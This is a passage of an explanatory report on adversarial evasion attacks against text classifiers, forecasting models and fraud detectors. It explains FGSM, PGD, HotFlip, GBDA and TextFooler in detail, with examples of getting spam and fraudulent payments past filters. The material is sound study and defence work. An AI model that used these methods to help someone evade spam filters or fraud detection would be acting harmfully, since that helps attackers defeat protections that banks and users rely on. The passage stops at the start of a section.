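# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and time-series forecasting models

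## What is an adversarial input?

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research papers use the term "adversarial example" for the same thing. For example, spammers pad advertisements with words from ordinary messages so that a filter lets them through. Similarly, a trader could place orders just to distort the prices that a forecasting model reads. The model under attack is called the victim model, and the difference between the original input and the altered one is called the perturbation.

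*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the inputs to a model that is already trained and in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by planting messages in the training data, which damages the model itself. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the SpamBayes filter's training messages could make the filter useless. The rest of this report covers only evasion attacks.

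### What the models take in and put out

A text classifier assigns a piece of text a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "legitimate". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Older classifiers just record which tokens occur. A neural network replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of often several hundred numbers, and computes the label from those vectors. Training tends to give similar vectors to tokens with similar uses. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025), in *Adversarial natural language processing*, survey the models in use, from naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each word as a separate piece of evidence, to recurrent networks and transformers such as BERT.

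A forecasting model takes numbers directly as input. It uses a look-back window, such as the last 96 hourly readings of electricity demand, to predict values over a horizon, such as the next 24 hours. Its error is the distance between the forecast and the actual values, rather than a wrong label. An attacker tries to make that error large or to move the forecast toward particular values.

Developers train both kinds of model by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For a classifier, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. For a forecast, the loss is often the average squared difference between predicted and actual values.

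The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises when each number it depends on increases slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to change them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input in the direction that raises the loss. The calculation is nearly the same, so anyone who has a copy of the model and can train it can also attack it.

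### Spam filters came first

Spammers were altering their messages to get past filters before researchers had a theory of it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a penalty for every change. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a weight that is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. The adversary looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the sum under the threshold, and sends the message unaltered if that penalty is greater than the value of getting through.

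Dalvi and colleagues tried this on a collection with 481 spam messages. At the mildest penalty they set for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 before any attack. By adding up to 20 words per message, the adversary got all 481 through. Replacing up to 20 existing words with synonyms instead got 408 through. A second filter, which calculated what the adversary would do and corrected for it, cut the misses to 93 for added words and 164 for synonyms. This defense relied on knowing the adversary's costs and the kind of change it would make, which defenders can't count on in practice.

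### The attack as an optimisation problem

Nearly ten years later the same weakness turned up in neural networks that classify images. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that they could change a network's answer with perturbations too small for the eye to notice, and that one altered image often misled several networks with different designs or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, summarise those results and build on them. The 2013 method looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label:

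$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) = y_{\text{target}}$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2$ its length, and $f$ the label the model outputs. As in the spammer's problem, the aim is to find the smallest change that works, but the size of a change is now the distance between images instead of a weight assigned to each word.

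Much later work turns the problem around. It fixes a limit on the perturbation and looks for the most damage possible within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)$$

where $y$ is the correct output, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which the attacker cannot change, and $L$ is the loss. The set $S$ contains every perturbation the attacker may use. It is the perturbation budget. For images, researchers often let $S$ be all perturbations that change no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, a limit known as the max norm or $\ell_\infty$.

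The meaning of any result depends heavily on the budget, which limits how much the attacker can change the input. This limit is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still give the altered input its original label. Without it, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and count the changed label as a successful attack.

As written, the formula describes an untargeted attack, in which any error counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one specific output, so they replace $y$ with that output and minimise the loss. The two attacks are the same for a classifier with only two labels, because there is only one wrong label to target. The difference is large for forecasts, since making a forecast as wrong as possible and making tomorrow's value 5% too high are separate goals that may need quite different perturbations.

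**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** Finding the exact maximum for a neural network is usually impractical, so attacks approximate it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a very cheap approximation, a single step:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The term $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one slope per entry. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, $+1$ or $-1$. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$ changes every entry by the maximum allowed amount, in the direction that raises the loss. The sizes of the slopes can be ignored because the limit applies to each entry separately, so changing one pixel by less would not allow another to change by more.

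Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes do so much harm because networks behave in a largely linear way. If a linear model's input has $n$ entries and its weights have average size $m$, shifting every entry by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction moves the model's score by $\varepsilon m n$. With weights of average size 0.1, the same shift of 0.01 per entry moves the score by 1 when the input has 1,000 entries and by 100 when it has 100,000. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because the effects of the individual shifts mostly cancel out.

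On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A stronger neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A quarter of the full brightness range is a large change, but they defend it because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. They also changed the label a classifier gave to a colour photograph using $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

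FGSM works, but probably not quite for the reason that led to it, which was that networks behave almost linearly around an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly by computing where a network switches from one linear piece to another. If the explanation were right, an input and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the network was considerably less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

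**Projected gradient descent (PGD).** If the loss bends along the way, one long step can end up in a poor place. PGD takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The expression in brackets is an FGSM step from the current position. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any result outside the budget to the nearest permitted point. Under the max-norm limit, this is clipping, which moves any entry more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. The method is called "descent" although it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

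A procedure like this could get stuck on a minor peak. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and researchers have used PGD as a benchmark ever since. The conjecture remains unproven and is based on experiments on images. If PGD fails to find an adversarial input, that is evidence that none is easy to find, but far from proof that none exists. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on the inputs that PGD produced, a defence called adversarial training.

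In FGSM and PGD, the attacker can change every entry of the input by a small amount, which is possible with pixels but not with words. Papernot and colleagues (2016) nevertheless adapted gradient-based attacks to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and were then widely used for both text and time series.

### What the attacker knows

Both methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attack with access to the parameters is a white-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and the model's design. They also give the main reason for studying such a strong attacker, which is that it tests a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker has none of this knowledge and can at most send inputs, called queries, to the victim model and see its outputs. A gray-box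 attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. In finance, it matters a good deal whether the attacker knows which features a company computes from the raw data as inputs to the model.

The attacker's method also depends on what a query returns. If the victim model returns its probabilities, the attacker can change the input slightly, query again, and estimate the gradient from how the probabilities change. If it returns only the final label, the attacker has to search for the boundary between labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

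Spam researchers had already reached this problem. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the adversary knew every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) called this assumption unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier by testing it. Their companion paper of the same year, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much such tests help an attacker. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on roughly half a million Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy (a form of logistic regression), and looked for "good words" that make a message look legitimate.

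Their attack with queries only requires knowing whether the filter blocks a message. The attacker starts with one message that gets through and one that the filter blocks, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. This produces a message that the filter only just classifies as spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to this message, one per query, and any word that gets it through is a good word. Another version uses more queries to also rank the good words by strength. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through.

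| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queries | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two when not under attack, missing 31% fewer spam messages. But it was far easier to beat once the attacker could send queries, because it put very large weights on a few words. Whether tens of thousands of queries are worthwhile depends on the scale of the attack. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

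The figures in the row without queries somewhat understate how many words an attacker would need to add. Lowd and Meek picked words that were common in a public collection of ordinary English and rare in public spam, and the table shows only the best collection for each filter. An attacker without feedback can't know which collection that is. Reuters news was the best against naive Bayes, at 112 words, but an attacker using it against the maximum entropy filter would have had to add 735.

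Choosing words in this way amounts to building a rough spam filter from public data and attacking it. Such a stand-in is called a surrogate model (NIST's term is "substitute"). The attacker trains or obtains a surrogate, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and sends the resulting input to the victim model. If the victim model also gets it wrong, the adversarial input has transferred. Some attackers train the surrogate on the victim model's answers to queries. Others use several surrogates at once and never query the victim model.

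Transferred inputs usually fool a model less often than inputs made using that model itself. Mądry and colleagues' hardened network for small colour photographs kept 64% accuracy against transferred inputs but only 46% against their strongest white-box attacks. The error rate can also depend on the direction of transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues found that inputs made on an ordinary network produced 19.6% errors on an adversarially trained one, while inputs made on the adversarially trained network produced 40.9% errors on the ordinary one. A transfer rate therefore describes a particular pair of models and is a poor measure of either model alone.

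Attackers outside the laboratory may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial inputs. The people who made those pages had cropped, masked or blurred the images instead of using optimisation.

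## How do changes to words and time series differ from changes to pixels?

Images are convenient to attack for reasons that don't apply to words and only partly apply to numerical series. A pixel's brightness is a number, so an attacker can raise it slightly without changing any other pixel and still have a valid image. The usual limit, the max norm, also roughly matches what people notice. Some other image measures match human perception better, but the simple ones are good enough for a budget of $\varepsilon$ to indicate roughly how noticeable a change is. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives audio as a similar case, where the change in decibels serves as the measure.

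### A gradient step lands between words

The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes two problems with applying the image formulas to text. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and the gradient with respect to the input doesn't exist because a word, unlike a pixel value, can't be increased slightly.

A white-box attacker can partly get around the missing gradient by computing one for the embeddings, which consist of ordinary numbers, and taking an FGSM step there. If a model has 30,000 tokens and each embedding has 300 numbers, the tokens are isolated points in a 300-dimensional space. A step away from the point for "good" will almost certainly land on a vector that matches no token. The model may well give a wrong answer for that vector, but the attacker can't submit it, because the input has to be text and no text produces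 that vector.

Papernot and colleagues' 2016 attack on recurrent networks takes a gradient step from the original word, then searches a dictionary for the real word closest to where the step ended. If the step was short, the closest word is probably still the original, so the text doesn't change. If it was long, the closest word is a different one, which may be far from where the step ended. The gradient only describes the loss near the original word, so the loss at the new word could even be lower than before.

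The resulting text can also be nonsense. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, criticised the 2016 attack because it limited the number of replaced words but ignored meaning and grammar, producing incoherent sentences. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, describe this as a general difficulty. A small numerical step in an image changes the colour too subtly to see, while the same kind of step in text causes a conspicuous change of word. Many text attacks use the gradient only to rank possible replacements, and some don't use it at all.

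### What counts as a small change to a text?

Changing one word can easily change what a sentence means, whereas changing one pixel almost never changes what a picture shows. Roth and colleagues give the example of a doctor who recommends regular exercise to improve health. Replacing "exercise" with "medication" makes the advice completely different.

Readers can also see any change to a text unless it uses invisible characters, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They propose four requirements to replace invisibility, and show how to break each one with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the requirement to keep the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the requirement to keep the grammar correct. Misspelling half the line leaves too little overlap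 with the original. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader would suspect that someone had tampered with it.

Which of these requirements matter depends on the attacker's goal. A plagiarist trying to evade a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone distributing a pirated PDF only needs to keep the content intact, because readers know the file has been altered and don't care. Preserving meaning is sometimes the wrong requirement. If a classifier separates modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

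An attack may try hundreds of candidate sentences, too many to show to people, so researchers rely on automatic proxies for human judgment, four of which are common. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an attack with access only to the victim model's final label, combines several proxies in a weighted sum.

Edit distance is the smallest number of operations that turn one text into another. Its simplest version, the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. The Levenshtein distance also allows insertions and deletions. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" are one word apart under both distances. "The film was not good" is one insertion away from "The film was good" under the Levenshtein distance. For attacks that misspell words, the distance counts characters instead of words.

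The share of words changed adjusts this for length. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, average it over $N$ documents:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{100\,H(x_i,\,x_i')}{|x_i|}$$

Here $H$ is the Hamming distance between document $x_i$ and its altered version $x_i'$, and $|x_i|$ is the number of words. The share of words changed can be large. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reports that TextFooler, a widely used attack, changes about 9 of the 39 words in an average news item.

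Sentence-embedding similarity is meant to measure meaning. A separate model, the encoder, turns each whole text into one vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The attack discards any candidate that scores below a threshold, which Chiang and Lee say is around 0.85 or lower in practice. The encoder is usually the Universal Sentence Encoder.

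Fluency is how natural a text looks to a language model, a model that predicts each word from the words before it. The standard measure is perplexity:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the language model gave to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Guo and colleagues use GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and treat a rise in perplexity as a sign of awkward text.

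The number of edits doesn't measure how much the meaning changed, and a fluent sentence can mean the opposite of the original. Embedding similarity is therefore the only check on meaning, and it detects reversals poorly.

### A high similarity score for the opposite meaning

Inserting "not" after "may" in the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" reverses its meaning. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared this headline with a simple negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". One encoder, gte-base, gave the negation a similarity score of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. Eight of the nine encoders tested rated the negation as closer to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated them equally close.

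Cao found the same problem beyond the headline, in a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When a pair was rated roughly equivalent, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to its paraphrase about half the time. They did better on pairs rated nearly identical, but still placed the paraphrase closer in only 77% of cases.

If an attack relies on such a score, an error in the score can be mistaken for an error by the classifier. Morris gives an example with a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", it correctly predicted that "Two men are sitting down" follows. The attack changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly switched to "contradiction". But the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the original and altered versions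 of that sentence a score of 0.93, so this counts as a successful attack under the usual rules, even though only the encoder made a mistake.

How often this happens is less clear. Chiang and Lee replaced words in news items with antonyms and found that the similarity score fell about as slowly as it did with synonyms. Morris searched for such failures and found them less than half as often as genuine attacks. But he counted only sentences with at least three antonyms swapped in, so his test would miss a single "not" or synonyms that don't fit the context.

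Counter-fitted word embeddings, which some attacks use to choose replacements, are better at filtering out antonyms. They are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee found that the embeddings separate true synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 where guessing would give 0.5. The embeddings score only 0.63 at separating true synonyms from synonyms of the wrong sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". Tests with human readers have also shown that many supposedly equivalent sentences are not equivalent.

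Newer work often uses a large language model to judge whether the meaning has been preserved. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording text, pairs such a judge with edit distance, because a text that has barely changed will pass any test of meaning. Embedding similarity mostly agreed with the judge, so including it would have added little information. That agreement is weak evidence for embeddings in general, because the service is designed to preserve meaning and the hard cases are changes that reverse it. The judge is also a model and can be wrong.

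Researchers have to choose a threshold for whichever proxy they use. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses a language model's similarity score from 1 to 10, and raising the threshold makes it harder for the attack to succeed. Attack success rates from papers with different thresholds are therefore not comparable, as Roth and colleagues also point out. A rival attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 27.6%, while Singh and colleagues' attack cut it to 5.8% but changed nearly twice as many words.

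### A forecast has no wrong label

Numerical series look much closer to images than text does. Prices and meter readings are numbers, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the input, and a small step gives another valid input. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the first attacks on forecasting models used image methods with squared error in place of the cross-entropy loss. Adapting the code takes few changes, but judging what the attack has achieved is much harder.

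An attack on a classifier succeeds when the answer flips from right to wrong, and the attacker can stop there. A forecast has no such point, so success is a matter of degree. If an attack shifts a forecast of electricity demand from 500 to 510 megawatts, a grid operator with 50 megawatts in reserve might not care, while a trader might lose money. Researchers usually report how much the error grew or how close the forecast came to the attacker's target. They can also calculate an attack success rate, but it depends on the cut-off they choose.

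*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) covers both aims with one objective:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \sigma\, L\big(f(x+\delta),\ y\big)$$

Here $f(x+\delta)$ is the forecast from the altered look-back window and $y$ is a reference path over the horizon. The attacker pushes the forecast away from the reference when $\sigma=+1$ and pulls it closer when $\sigma=-1$. Attackers may also want something between these two, such as forecasts that are consistently too high, which *INTARG* (2026) lists among the goals in earlier work.

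An untargeted attack would ideally push the forecast away from the true value, but the attacker has to act before that value is known. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) and the 2025 study of pretrained forecasting models instead use the model's own forecast from the unaltered data as the reference. Pushing the forecast away from this reference can make it more accurate. If the model forecasts 100 and the true value turns out to be 110, an attack that moves the forecast to 108 reduces the error from 10 to 2.

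The substitution also stops basic FGSM from working. Before any change, the forecast equals the reference, so the squared error is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. FGSM's single step therefore leaves the input unchanged. An attacker has to start from a slightly randomised input or use a different reference.

An attacker who doesn't control the data feed also can't change every value, although the image formula assumes this is possible. The look-back window contains past values, such as yesterday's share prices, which many other people already have by the time the model reads them. The attacker can influence only new values, but each one then stays in the window for many later forecasts. Another option is to alter a different series. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) examines whether an attacker can mislead a model about one stock by changing the data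 for others, and treats the proper definition of a perturbation for time series as an open question.

The max norm is a poor guide to what people notice in a series. Say a thermometer records 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees, and an attacker may change each reading by up to 0.5. Adding 0.5 to every reading gives the same gentle slope slightly higher up. Alternately adding and subtracting 0.5 gives 20.5, 19.6, 20.7 and 19.8, a zigzag that anyone looking at the plot would question. Both changes have a max norm of 0.5. On a jumpy series such as minute-by-minute share prices, the zigzag might pass unnoticed. *Fre-CW* (2025) describes an earlier attack that adds a penalty for roughness, and other researchers limit how many time steps they change. If the series is monitored only by an alarm that goes off above a certain value or after a sudden jump, the attacker just has to stay below those thresholds.

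### Payments mix categories with amounts

A bank's record of a customer's card payments resembles both text and a numerical series. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) describes each transaction as a merchant category code for the type of shop, together with an amount and sometimes a time and place. The code is discrete, like a word, so there is no value halfway between a petrol station and a jeweller, but an attacker can adjust the amount by a cent. The attacker can't change some fields at all, and can usually add payments but not edit old ones. Many fraud models also use aggregated features that a single payment barely changes.

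Software often approves a payment without anyone looking at it, and in those cases a limit based on human perception has no purpose. The attacker is limited instead by cost, much as in the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, where each change carried a penalty. Banks also employ people to review suspicious cases, so *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) counts an attack as successful if the system passes a fraudulent transaction as genuine or if a human inspector fails to notice it. *FRAUDability* (2023) uses measures closer to what a thief cares about: the share of fraudulent payments that get through, how long detection takes and how much money the thief steals.

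| | Images | Text | Numerical series | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Any pixel, by a small amount | Whole words or characters | Values, by any amount, but in practice mostly new ones | Category, amount and timing of the attacker's own payments |
| How researchers measure size | Largest change to any pixel, or another norm | Edit distance, share of words changed, embedding similarity, perplexity | Largest change to any value, number of time steps changed, roughness | Number of payments added or altered, and their cost |
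| Whom the attacker must fool | The model, but not a person looking at the picture | The model, and often a reader who might become suspicious | The model, and anyone watching the plot or any automatic alarm | The model, and sometimes a fraud investigator |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A wrong label, while the correct label stays the same | A larger error, or a forecast closer to the attacker's target | An approved fraud, late detection, more money stolen |

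## How does an attacker choose which words to replace?

A ten-word sentence with ten synonyms for each word has about 26 billion versions, so an attacker can't try them all. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that collects published attacks in a common form, splits each attack into four parts. The goal defines what counts as success, such as any wrong label. The transformation generates possible replacements for a word. The constraints rule out replacements that would change the text too much. The search method determines which of the remaining replacements to try, and in what order.

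In the library's entry for the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, for example, the goal is any wrong label. The transformation replaces a word with one of up to eight neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. The constraints include changing at most 20% of the words and leaving words such as "the" alone. The search method is a genetic algorithm. New attacks often change several of these parts at once, which makes it hard to tell whether a better result comes from a better search or from looser constraints.

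Which search methods are possible depends on whether the attacker can see the victim model's gradient, its probabilities or only its final label.

### Using the gradient to rank real words

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao et al., 2017) uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would rise if one real token replaced another, then makes the swap with the highest estimate. This avoids taking a gradient step on the embeddings, which usually ends at a point that matches no word.

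Suppose token $a$ is at position $i$ of the text. Its embedding is $e_a$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Each entry of $g_i$ is a slope, so a small change $d$ in the embedding changes the loss by about $d \cdot g_i$. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the embedding by $e_b - e_a$, and therefore

$$L(\text{text with } b) - L(\text{text with } a)\ \approx\ (e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i$$

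Ebrahimi and colleagues write the estimate with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the token present and a 0 for every other token. The two forms are equivalent by the chain rule, because a model computes a token's embedding by multiplying its one-hot vector by a fixed table.

In an invented example where each embedding has two numbers, the original word "good" has embedding $(1.0,\ 0.5)$, and the gradient at its position is $(-2,\ 1)$. The candidate replacements are "decent", with embedding $(0.6,\ 0.9)$, and "great", with embedding $(1.4,\ 0.3)$.

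$$\text{decent:}\quad (-0.4,\ 0.4)\cdot(-2,\ 1) = 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2$$

$$\text{great:}\quad (0.4,\ -0.2)\cdot(-2,\ 1) = -0.8 - 0.2 = -1.0$$

The attacker picks "decent", which should raise the loss by 1.2. But if the loss started at 0.1, the estimate for "great" would put the new loss at −0.9, which is impossible for a cross-entropy loss. The gradient describes the loss only near the original word, so the estimate is more useful for ranking swaps than for predicting the new loss. The attacker still has to run the model on the altered text to check the actual loss.

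The gradient method is fast because one run of the model and one gradient calculation give $g_i$ for every position, which is enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap. Testing every swap directly in a 40-word text with a vocabulary of 30,000 would take 1.2 million runs. To change several words, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising altered texts, recalculates the gradient for each and adds one more swap.

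*HotFlip* focuses on changing characters and tests whole-word replacement only as a demonstration. A replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original and an embedding with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and very common words could not be replaced. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one negative review, changing "good" to "terrific" in a remark about the film's name was enough. The strict rules probably explain the low success rate more than the gradient does, since attacks that may change more words succeed far more often. *OutFlip* (2021) later used the same gradient-based estimate for words to generate training examples for a model that must recognise requests outside its known categories.

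### Optimising probabilities instead of words

HotFlip makes one discrete swap at a time. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) instead turns the choice of words into a problem that ordinary gradient descent can solve. Its gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The attack starts with nearly all the probability on the original tokens, then adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent.

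The victim model then receives a weighted average of embeddings at each position. If a position has probability 0.7 for "worry" and 0.3 for "hell", the model receives 0.7 times the first embedding plus 0.3 times the second. The average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them.

Such an average again matches no real word. GBDA reduces this problem with a technique known as Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and then sharpens the result. A setting called the temperature controls the sharpening. At a low temperature, each random draw puts almost all its weight on one token, so the model receives something close to a real text. The optimisation minimises the average over many such draws of

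$$\ell_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\cdot(\text{awkwardness}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\cdot(1-\text{similarity})$$

The first term falls to zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a chosen margin. The fluency term penalizes text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the similarity score compares the contextual embeddings of individual tokens. The two weights $\lambda$ set how much fluency and similarity count. This attack therefore treats losses of fluency and meaning as penalties to trade off, whereas HotFlip applies its limits as fixed rules.

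After 100 optimisation steps, the attacker draws up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities, stopping when one fools the model. Against BERT, GBDA cut accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, a collection of short news items on four topics, and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. The texts often scored well for similarity to the originals, but some clearly differed in content. In an item about the European Union's accession talks with Turkey, the attack replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona".

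GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. *SPARTA* (2025), which attacks models that find objects in images from written descriptions, uses GBDA as a white-box comparison and notes the same limitation. When the attacker submits the text, it can also split into different tokens from the ones GBDA chose. In an example from Guo and colleagues, "jui" and "cy" join to form "juicy", but the model's software splits that word into "juic" and "y". They found this in only about 2% of tokens, and it had little effect on the results.

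### TextFooler, step by step

Most companies don't give outsiders access to a model's gradient, but some return probabilities. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for this case. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and query the victim model. The word's importance is the fall in the probability of the correct label. If the deletion flips the label, add the rise in the probability of the new label.
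2. Rank the words by importance and drop very common ones such as "the".
3. For the most important word, find up to 50 neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
4. Discard any neighbour with a different part of speech, and any that lowers the sentence-embedding similarity too far.
5. Query the model with each remaining candidate in place. If any candidate flips the label, choose the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop.
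6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label the most, and go to the next word.

Take the review "A charming film with a superb cast", which a classifier labels positive. The words and probabilities below are invented.

| Stage | Change | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.94 |
| Ranking | Delete "superb" | 0.58 |
| Ranking | Delete "charming" | 0.71 |
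| Ranking | Delete "cast" | 0.92 |
| Ranking | Delete "film" | 0.93 |
| First replacement | "superb" to "excellent" | 0.95 |
| First replacement | "superb" to "magnificent" | 0.81 |
| First replacement | "superb" to "sumptuous" | 0.62 |
| Second replacement | also "charming" to "delightful" | 0.57 |
| Second replacement | also "charming" to "cute" | 0.44 |
| Second replacement | also "charming" to "quaint" | 0.31 |

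TextFooler tries to replace "superb" first because deleting it has the largest effect. No synonym flips the label, so it keeps "sumptuous" and moves on to "charming". Both "cute" and "quaint" now flip the label, so TextFooler chooses whichever keeps the sentence closer in meaning to the original, even though "quaint" lowers the probability further. If it chooses "cute", the result is "A cute film with a sumptuous cast". The attack has used 14 queries: one for the original, seven for deletions (including three common words not in the table) and six for replacements.

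This is a greedy search, which takes the best option at each step and never goes back. It would not test whether "magnificent" and "quaint" together would also have worked and sounded more natural.

To test how much the ranking matters, Jin and colleagues chose words at random while changing the same share of the text. BERT then kept 80.8% accuracy on AG News, compared with 12.5% when TextFooler ranked the words. Removing the sentence-similarity check had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy on IMDB from 13.6% to 11.2%. The attack therefore works mainly because classifiers rely on a few words, which an attacker can find by deleting them.

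On IMDB, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. Its attack success rate, which counts only reviews that BERT had originally classified correctly, was about 85%. An older convolutional network, which looks at a few neighbouring words at a time, fell from 89.2% to zero with 3.5% of the words changed. The altered texts did not transfer well to other models, which still classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly.

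### What other score-based attacks change

Four other attacks also use the victim model's probabilities but change different parts of this procedure.

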